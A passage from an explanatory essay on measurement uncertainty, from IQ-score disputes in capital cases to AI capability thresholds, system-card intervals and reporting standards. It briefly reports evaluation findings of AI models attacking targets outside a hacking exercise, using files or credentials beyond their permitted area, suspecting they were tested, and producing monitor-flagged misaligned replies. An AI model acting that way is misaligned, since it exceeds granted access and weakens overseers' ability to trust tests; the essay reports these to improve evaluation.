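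A *composite score* corrects for this by putting the average back on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. If k tests have an average correlation of r with one another, the standard deviation of a person's average score, across the population, is

15 × √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k).

Dividing the average's distance from 100 by the square-root term gives

composite = 100 + (average − 100)/√((1 + (k − 1)r)/k).

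With five tests and a correlation of 0.8, the square root is 0.917. Smith's average is 25.4 points below 100, so his composite is 100 − 25.4/0.917, or 72.3. About 4.5% of people would score 74.6 or lower on one test, but about 3.2% would average that low over all five.

The composite also has a smaller standard error than any single score. If each test has a standard error of 2.5 points and the errors are unrelated, the composite's is 2.5/√5 divided by the same square root, or about 1.2 points. The result depends on the correlation:

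| Average correlation between the tests | Smith's composite | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70.9 | 68.4 to 73.4 |
| 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.9 to 74.7 |
| 0.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 to 75.8 |

None of the expert witnesses calculated a composite, so these correlations are only illustrations. They show that whether the interval includes 70 could depend on a figure that nobody gave the trial court.

The same correction applies to AI models when a buyer combines scores that give each model's position relative to other models. A model well above average on five benchmarks is more exceptional than the average of its five positions suggests. The correction doesn't apply to plain success rates. If an agent solves 70% of one set of tasks and 74% of another set of the same size, it has solved 72% of all the tasks.

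### What the justices disagreed about

Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the main dissent, would have told courts they may use any reasonable method of combining scores, and he named three. They may calculate a composite score and reject the prisoner's claim if its entire interval is above 70. If they lack the data for a composite, they may take the median, provided the 95% intervals of all the scores overlap. Or they may rely on an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster.

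These methods could lead to different outcomes for Smith. His median score is 74, which would defeat his claim, but a composite based on a correlation of 0.8 has an interval that just reaches 70, which would not defeat it. The median ignores how rare it is to score low on every test, which is the same flaw the APA finds in the average.

Alito's strongest criticism was of an earlier decision by the appeals court, which had relied on the lower end of the range for Smith's lowest score. That rule becomes easier to satisfy with every test a person takes. Someone with a true score of 78 has a 12% chance of scoring 75 or below on one test, which would bring the range down to 70. Over five tests, the chance that at least one score is that low rises to 46%. (The appeals court later said that it had considered all the evidence together.)

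One method Alabama suggested, taking only the highest score, has the opposite fault. A person with a true score of 68 who takes five tests has about a 70% chance of scoring above 70 at least once. The APA calls both rules unsound.

A test score can overstate a person's intelligence. The APA points out that some questions happen to suit a person's knowledge better than others, and practice on similar tests can also raise a score. Alito argued that higher scores are usually more accurate because tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score, but he went too far in claiming that nothing makes a person look more intelligent than they are.

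The argument is stronger for AI capability tests, because poor instructions or a broken tool can easily hide an ability, while a model rarely completes a long, difficult task by luck. If testers try five scaffolds, the highest score is therefore often the best guide to what the model can do, as long as they rule out leaked answers and lenient grading. That score still includes some good luck, so they should run the winning scaffold again on new tasks.

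Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, supported the dismissal. She noted that the lower courts had heard no evidence comparing the methods, and that both sides accepted that no single formula is required. She thought the trial court was right to consider each score with its margin of error, alongside expert testimony and evidence about Smith's daily life.

She also cited a professional association's view that when scores cluster far below 100, regression to the mean implies that the true score may be even lower. That holds for a composite score, which is further from 100 than the average of its parts. But Alito defined a true score as the average over many repetitions of a test, and regression to the mean implies that the expected value of that average is closer to 100 than a single low score is. With a reliability of 0.97, the expected true score for someone who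 scores 72 on one test is 100 − 0.97 × 28, or 72.8.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined Alito's dissent and also wrote his own, arguing that the Court should overrule *Atkins*, a disagreement that no method of combining scores could settle.

Statistics can't settle the rest of the dispute either, because both sides could accept the same interval and still disagree about whether the remaining doubt should favour the prisoner or the state. Alito objected that the lower courts had found only that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or less, when Smith had to prove that it was. The majority in *Hall* had been more concerned about the risk of executing someone who is disabled.

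### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers face a similar choice. Several publish safety frameworks with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A developer can compare its best estimate of a model's ability with the threshold, or ask whether the test result rules out an ability that high.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that would solve at least half of a certain kind of task, and a new model solves 42 out of 100. The point estimate, 42%, is below the threshold. The *one-sided upper bound* is the highest true rate that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level. It comes from Wilson's formula with z = 1.645 instead of 1.96, because all of the 5% risk of error is on one side. For 42 out of 100 the bound is 50.2%, so we can't rule out that the model is over the threshold, though we could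 have if it had solved 41.

The two rules make different mistakes:

| Rule for leaving out the safeguards | Chance of leaving them out at a true rate of 50% | Chance of adding them at a true rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 50% | 46% | 3% |
| Upper bound below 50% | 4% | 38% |

Which rule is better depends on the cost of each mistake. If q is the chance that the model is over the threshold, the developer should add the safeguards when

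q × cost of leaving them out wrongly > (1 − q) × cost of adding them needlessly.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when q is above 50%, which is roughly the same as acting when the point estimate is above the threshold. If wrongly leaving out the safeguards is 19 times as bad as wrongly adding them, the developer should act when q is above 5%. Acting when the 95% upper bound is above the threshold comes close to that rule, provided the developer had no strong opinion about the model before the test. A ratio of 19 may well be too low for a threshold that concerns weapons capable of mass casualties. The point estimate may be good enough for a threshold that only triggers an extra internal review.

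The choice of rule also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. Under the upper-bound rule, a small test makes it harder to show that a model is below the threshold, so a developer with a safe model has a reason to run a larger one. If a framework instead required safeguards only after a test proved that the model was over the threshold, a developer who wanted to avoid them would have a reason to run a small test. With ten tasks, for example, even a model that solved seven would have a lower bound below 50%.

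A third option, following *Hall*, is to collect more evidence when a score is near the cut-off. The developer with a score of 42 could run another 300 tasks. If the model solved 42% of those too, the upper bound would fall to about 46%. The developer should decide on the larger test before seeing the first result, or account for the second look when calculating the bound, because a developer that keeps testing until the bound drops below the threshold will sometimes succeed by luck.

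### When a difference isn't significant

Developers also use experiments with people to judge whether a model gives dangerous help, and these raise the same problem. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

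This result doesn't prove that the models didn't help, because the percentages correspond to only four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 percentage points. Effects in that range run from AI making novices much less likely to finish to AI roughly doubling their chance, from 6.6% to more than 13%.

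A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate in the internet group. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on completing the whole set of tasks, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for individual tasks, which more people completed, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

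The trial rules out a tenfold increase in novices' success, at least for those models and tasks, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Whether this is reassuring depends on the smallest increase the developer considers unacceptable. The interval also doesn't apply to the much stronger models released since.

Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its framework has a lower threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel types. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, and judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

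A narrow uncertainty interval well below the threshold is good evidence that the tested model is below it, but the next model could jump over the threshold in a single release. A developer can allow for this by setting a warning level below the threshold, with a gap as large as the biggest jump it has seen between releases. If it has seen ten jumps, and those and the next one all come from the same distribution, the chance that the next jump exceeds the gap is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A step change would break that assumption, so the chance could be higher.

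## What an evaluation report should state

People outside a company can judge whether a model is safely below a cut-off only if the company reports how uncertain the score is. AI developers publish most of their safety results in the system cards that accompany new models, and the cards from autumn 2026 report this uncertainty inconsistently.

### System cards from autumn 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful help. Astra resisted 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, with an interval of 95.6% to 98.7%. OpenAI doesn't explain what these intervals cover, but their widths match the chance variation expected from about 370 unrelated prompts. They probably don't allow for a new kind of attacker or for mistakes by the grader.

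The table of health benchmarks has no intervals, although Astra leads its predecessor by only 1.3 points on one benchmark. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had configured the original tests incorrectly. An interval around the original scores wouldn't have accounted for that mistake.

Intervals matter most near a threshold. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, just under the threshold of 80%, but the Wilson interval is about 67% to 88%. OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology anyway, so the decision didn't depend on this score. On a test of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research, Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI describes as below its threshold for self-improvement. The interval runs from 63% to 88%, so 41 bugs are far too few to justify reporting two decimal places.

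Readers can calculate an interval if they have the counts. The UK AI Security Institute gave the counts for its tests of Astra in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The second result gives an interval of 0.1% to 1.4%.

OpenAI also forecast how Astra would behave when its own staff used it for coding. It replayed 54,218 past tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI reports this as 53% fewer flags. If the flags are unrelated, an approximate interval for the ratio is

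(34/73) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/73)),

which means between 30% and 69% fewer. The same calculation for GPT-6 Sol, which had 36% fewer flags on a slightly smaller set, gives 6% to 57%. OpenAI treats the forecast as evidence about internal use and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. It also repeatedly warns that error rates on its hardest tests are not the rates in ordinary use.

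*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The article gives no intervals, but if 1,800 scenarios were independent, the 0.2-point difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The results therefore show a clear improvement over Mythos 5.1, but not over Opus 5.5. Anthropic adds that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in deployment harder to predict.

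An interval around a result doesn't help readers check a decision unless they know the cut-off. Anthropic had experts work on biology problems with the model's help, and in one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have crossed its higher biology threshold.

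### How often uncertainty goes unreported

These gaps also affect forecasters who combine results from many system cards and benchmarks. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records up to 12 August 2026, but audited the records instead. Only seven of the 62 selected systems, all of them closed, had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon, so a curve relating the two would be based on just those seven. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon.

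METR's time-horizon programme also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These results share tasks and methods and may share errors, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements. The audit doesn't cover all AI systems, and Costa doesn't blame METR for the lack of similar programmes elsewhere.

Changes to a test can also distort a trend. METR measured seven systems with both its original task set and the larger one it adopted in January 2026. Costa found that one doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with an interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling time of seven months on the old set would then be 5.8 months (7/1.206) on the new one, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.9 months. A forecaster who joined the two series without converting them could mistake part of this difference for faster progress. Seven systems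 are too few to settle the conversion, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a 10% departure from a one-to-one match between doublings.

Surveys suggest that research papers often fail to report uncertainty. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, cites a review in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. *Measurement Without Validity* examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. In about 80% of the papers, the measure was missing, incomplete or wrong for the design, though the figure ranged from 61% to 84% depending on who coded the papers. These 55 papers were chosen to illustrate particular problems, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

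### Rules for reporting

Other fields have had written rules for decades. Under the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, test developers should state what each score is for and provide evidence for that use. They should also give the standard error in the same units as the score, including for scores near any cut-off. For GPT-6 Sol's score of 79.2%, that would mean publishing the standard error for scores around 80%.

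Medicine has checklists that researchers complete when they publish, STARD for studies of diagnostic tests and TRIPOD+AI for studies of prediction models. For AI, NIST has drafted voluntary practices, AI 800-2, for running automated benchmarks on language models.

| Rules | Purpose | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing *Standards* (2014) | Intended uses and test-takers | Standard error, including near cut-offs |
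| STARD (2015) | Intended use and clinical role | Precision of accuracy estimates, such as 95% intervals |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Intended purpose and target population | Intervals for performance, including in key subgroups |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Objective of the evaluation | Statistical analysis and qualified claims |

NIST's draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of test items. It also warns that prompt wording and the test environment may affect scores in ways that the analysis doesn't capture. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that evaluators should measure those effects. It recommends repeated runs, reworded instructions and deliberately broken tools, the methods that Rabanser and colleagues used.

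The Princeton researchers also want reports to include the worst failures and how serious they were. When they checked transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all the models. In the support company's 70% score, a refund to the wrong customer counts the same as a harmless failure to find an order, so the company should report the two separately. The researchers add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist staff but not to work unsupervised.

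These additions would give the company a much better idea of how its agent varies under test conditions, but the company still wouldn't know how far real customers differ from the test.

The evidence that reporting rules work is modest. Korevaar and colleagues (2014) combined six comparisons of diagnostic studies published before and after the first version of the STARD checklist. The later studies reported 1.4 more of its 25 items on average, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.2. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues (2020) compared 70 articles from before and after the original TRIPOD checklist and found no clear improvement, with 74% of items reported before and 76% after. Other changes over time could have affected both results, and both comparisons cover the early years of their checklists.

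Optional rules will probably change practice even less. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard format for AI results that requires details of the metric but leaves uncertainty optional, so a developer could complete a card without giving a standard error. A regulator or publisher that wants intervals should accept only reports that include them.

### What an error bar should show

Even when developers draw error bars, readers often can't tell what the bars mean. Many extend one standard error on each side of the score, which gives about a 68% interval. Others show a 95% interval, which is almost twice as wide.

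Two charts that look identical can represent very different evidence, depending on what their error bars show. Suppose two models' scores have equal standard errors and their bars just touch. If each bar extends one standard error either side of the score, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so the difference is 2/√2 = 1.41 of its own standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. If the bars are 95% intervals, the difference is 3.92/√2 = 2.77 of its own standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only 0.6% of the time.

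Arawjo recommends clearly labelled 95% intervals, and notes that METR already uses 95% intervals for time horizons. Anthropic labelled one set of results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. Arawjo also suggests fading the bars beyond the 95% limits, because readers tend to treat a sharp edge as a boundary between possible and impossible values. For comparing two models on the same tasks, an interval for the paired difference is more useful than separate error bars for each model.

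The label should also state what varied. A checklist for conference papers, reproduced in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), has authors name the sources of variation, the method of calculation and its assumptions. Omitting this information can hide a large error. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses 64 results from a detector trained eight times on each of eight draws of audit data. Treating all 64 as independent would typically have made the intervals 2.1 times too narrow, because results from the same data are related. The paper instead reports one band for the variation from redrawing the data and another for the variation from retraining the detector.

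The report should also state the conditions that stayed fixed. For the support company, these are the model version, the scaffold, the instructions, the grader and the dates of the test. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) adds to this list the population the conclusion applies to and the number of cases in each group.

The report should state bias separately from the interval. If the company knows that its grader adds 4 points to the score, it should subtract them and widen the interval only to account for uncertainty in that correction. Widening the interval by 4 points on both sides instead would leave the estimate too high. If the company knows the direction of a bias but not its size, it should say whether the bias raises or lowers the score.

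### The support company's report

Suppose the company has now checked that its 200 tasks match the mix of real requests and has found no net error in its grader. Its best forecast is still 70%, and it has three estimates of random error, each a standard deviation in percentage points:

- **Items: 4.8.** This is the standard error from the choice of tasks, including the effect of families.
- **Scaffold: 4.** Engineers will make small changes before launch. (A complete replacement would add more than 9 points on the variances assumed earlier.)
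- **Setting: 6.** In earlier releases, success with customers differed from the test result by about this much after the company removed the first two sources of error.

If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

total standard deviation = √(4.8² + 4² + 6²) = √75.04 ≈ 8.7.

The 95% prediction interval is 70 ± 1.96 × 8.7, or about 53% to 87%. Over thousands of requests, chance variation in individual outcomes adds almost nothing to the interval's width.

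The third estimate is easy to get wrong because the raw differences between earlier forecasts and outcomes already include errors from the choice of tasks and changes to the scaffold. If those differences had a standard deviation of 8.7 points, the company could use 8.7 as the total error, but adding the other two errors to it would count them twice.

The interval also assumes that errors from the scaffold and the setting are uncorrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, for instance because a scaffold tuned to the test handles real customers badly, the margin would grow from 17 to 19.5 points. The calculation further assumes no net bias. If disputed refunds made up 30% of requests, as in the earlier example, the forecast would need to be centred on 56%, however wide the interval.

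The last assumption is that the errors follow a bell curve. A success rate can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so this approximation is poor near the ends of the scale. Using a bell curve on the log-odds scale instead gives a range of 51% to 84%. The change is small here but would be large for a success rate of 95%.

A company releasing its first product has no earlier releases to provide the 6. It can show how the forecast changes with different values:

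| Assumed setting error | Total standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 58% to 82% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 56% to 84% |
| 6 | 8.7 | 53% to 87% |
| 10 | 11.8 | 47% to 93% |

The calculation also helps the company decide what to test next. Doubling the number of task families would reduce the item error from 4.8 to 3.4 points, but the overall margin would fall only from 17 points to about 16. The setting accounts for nearly half of the variance, so data from real customers would help more.

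With the estimate of 6, the company's statement could read:

> The agent solved 140 of 200 test tasks (70%) in one run, with the June version of its scaffold. The company forecasts that the agent will solve about 70% of customers' requests next quarter, with a 95% prediction interval of 53% to 87%. This interval allows for the choice of tasks, small scaffold changes and the differences between testing and customer use seen in earlier releases. The company assumes that these errors are independent, roughly bell-shaped and unbiased. The forecast does not cover requests with photos or how often the agent invents returns policies. The company will publish the actual success rate after the quarter ends.

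### Will anyone use a range this wide?

A manager might ignore an interval of 53% to 87%, or use it as an excuse to put off a decision. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, and found that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly. However, a manager who trusts a forecast may still not act on it.

The interval is more useful if the company connects it to a decision. In the earlier example, a failed request costs $20 and a request handled by staff costs $5, so the agent saves money only if it solves more than 75% of requests. With a forecast of 70% and a standard deviation of 8.7 points, the chance that it saves money is about 28%. The expected cost of failures is $6 per request, compared with $5 for staff. Although the interval is wide, the forecast supports a limited trial and counts against a full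 launch.

A developer could still misuse a wide interval by citing only the end that suits it. Setting the decision rule before the test makes this harder. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI in high-stakes fields, recommends setting a minimum score for each part of an evaluation in advance, but acknowledges that its own example did not do so. The system in that example averaged 0.92 but would have failed a uniform minimum of 0.80 on two parts of the test. Because no minimum had been set beforehand, the paper records no decision to release the system.

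Some statisticians would object that the figure of 6 points for setting error may look more precise than it is. If the company calculated it from only five earlier releases, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 3.6 to 17 points, and the forecast's margin could be anywhere from 14 to 36 points. The company should therefore report how many releases the figure comes from. If there were only one or two, it should publish the table of scenarios instead of a single interval.

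Leaving setting error out would be worse than guessing it, because that amounts to assuming it is zero. The company can also replace the guess with data from a supervised trial. If the agent solved about 70% of 400 randomly chosen customer requests under staff supervision, the margin of error would be roughly 4.5 percentage points, provided the requests were unrelated and next quarter's customers, scaffold and conditions resembled those in the trial.
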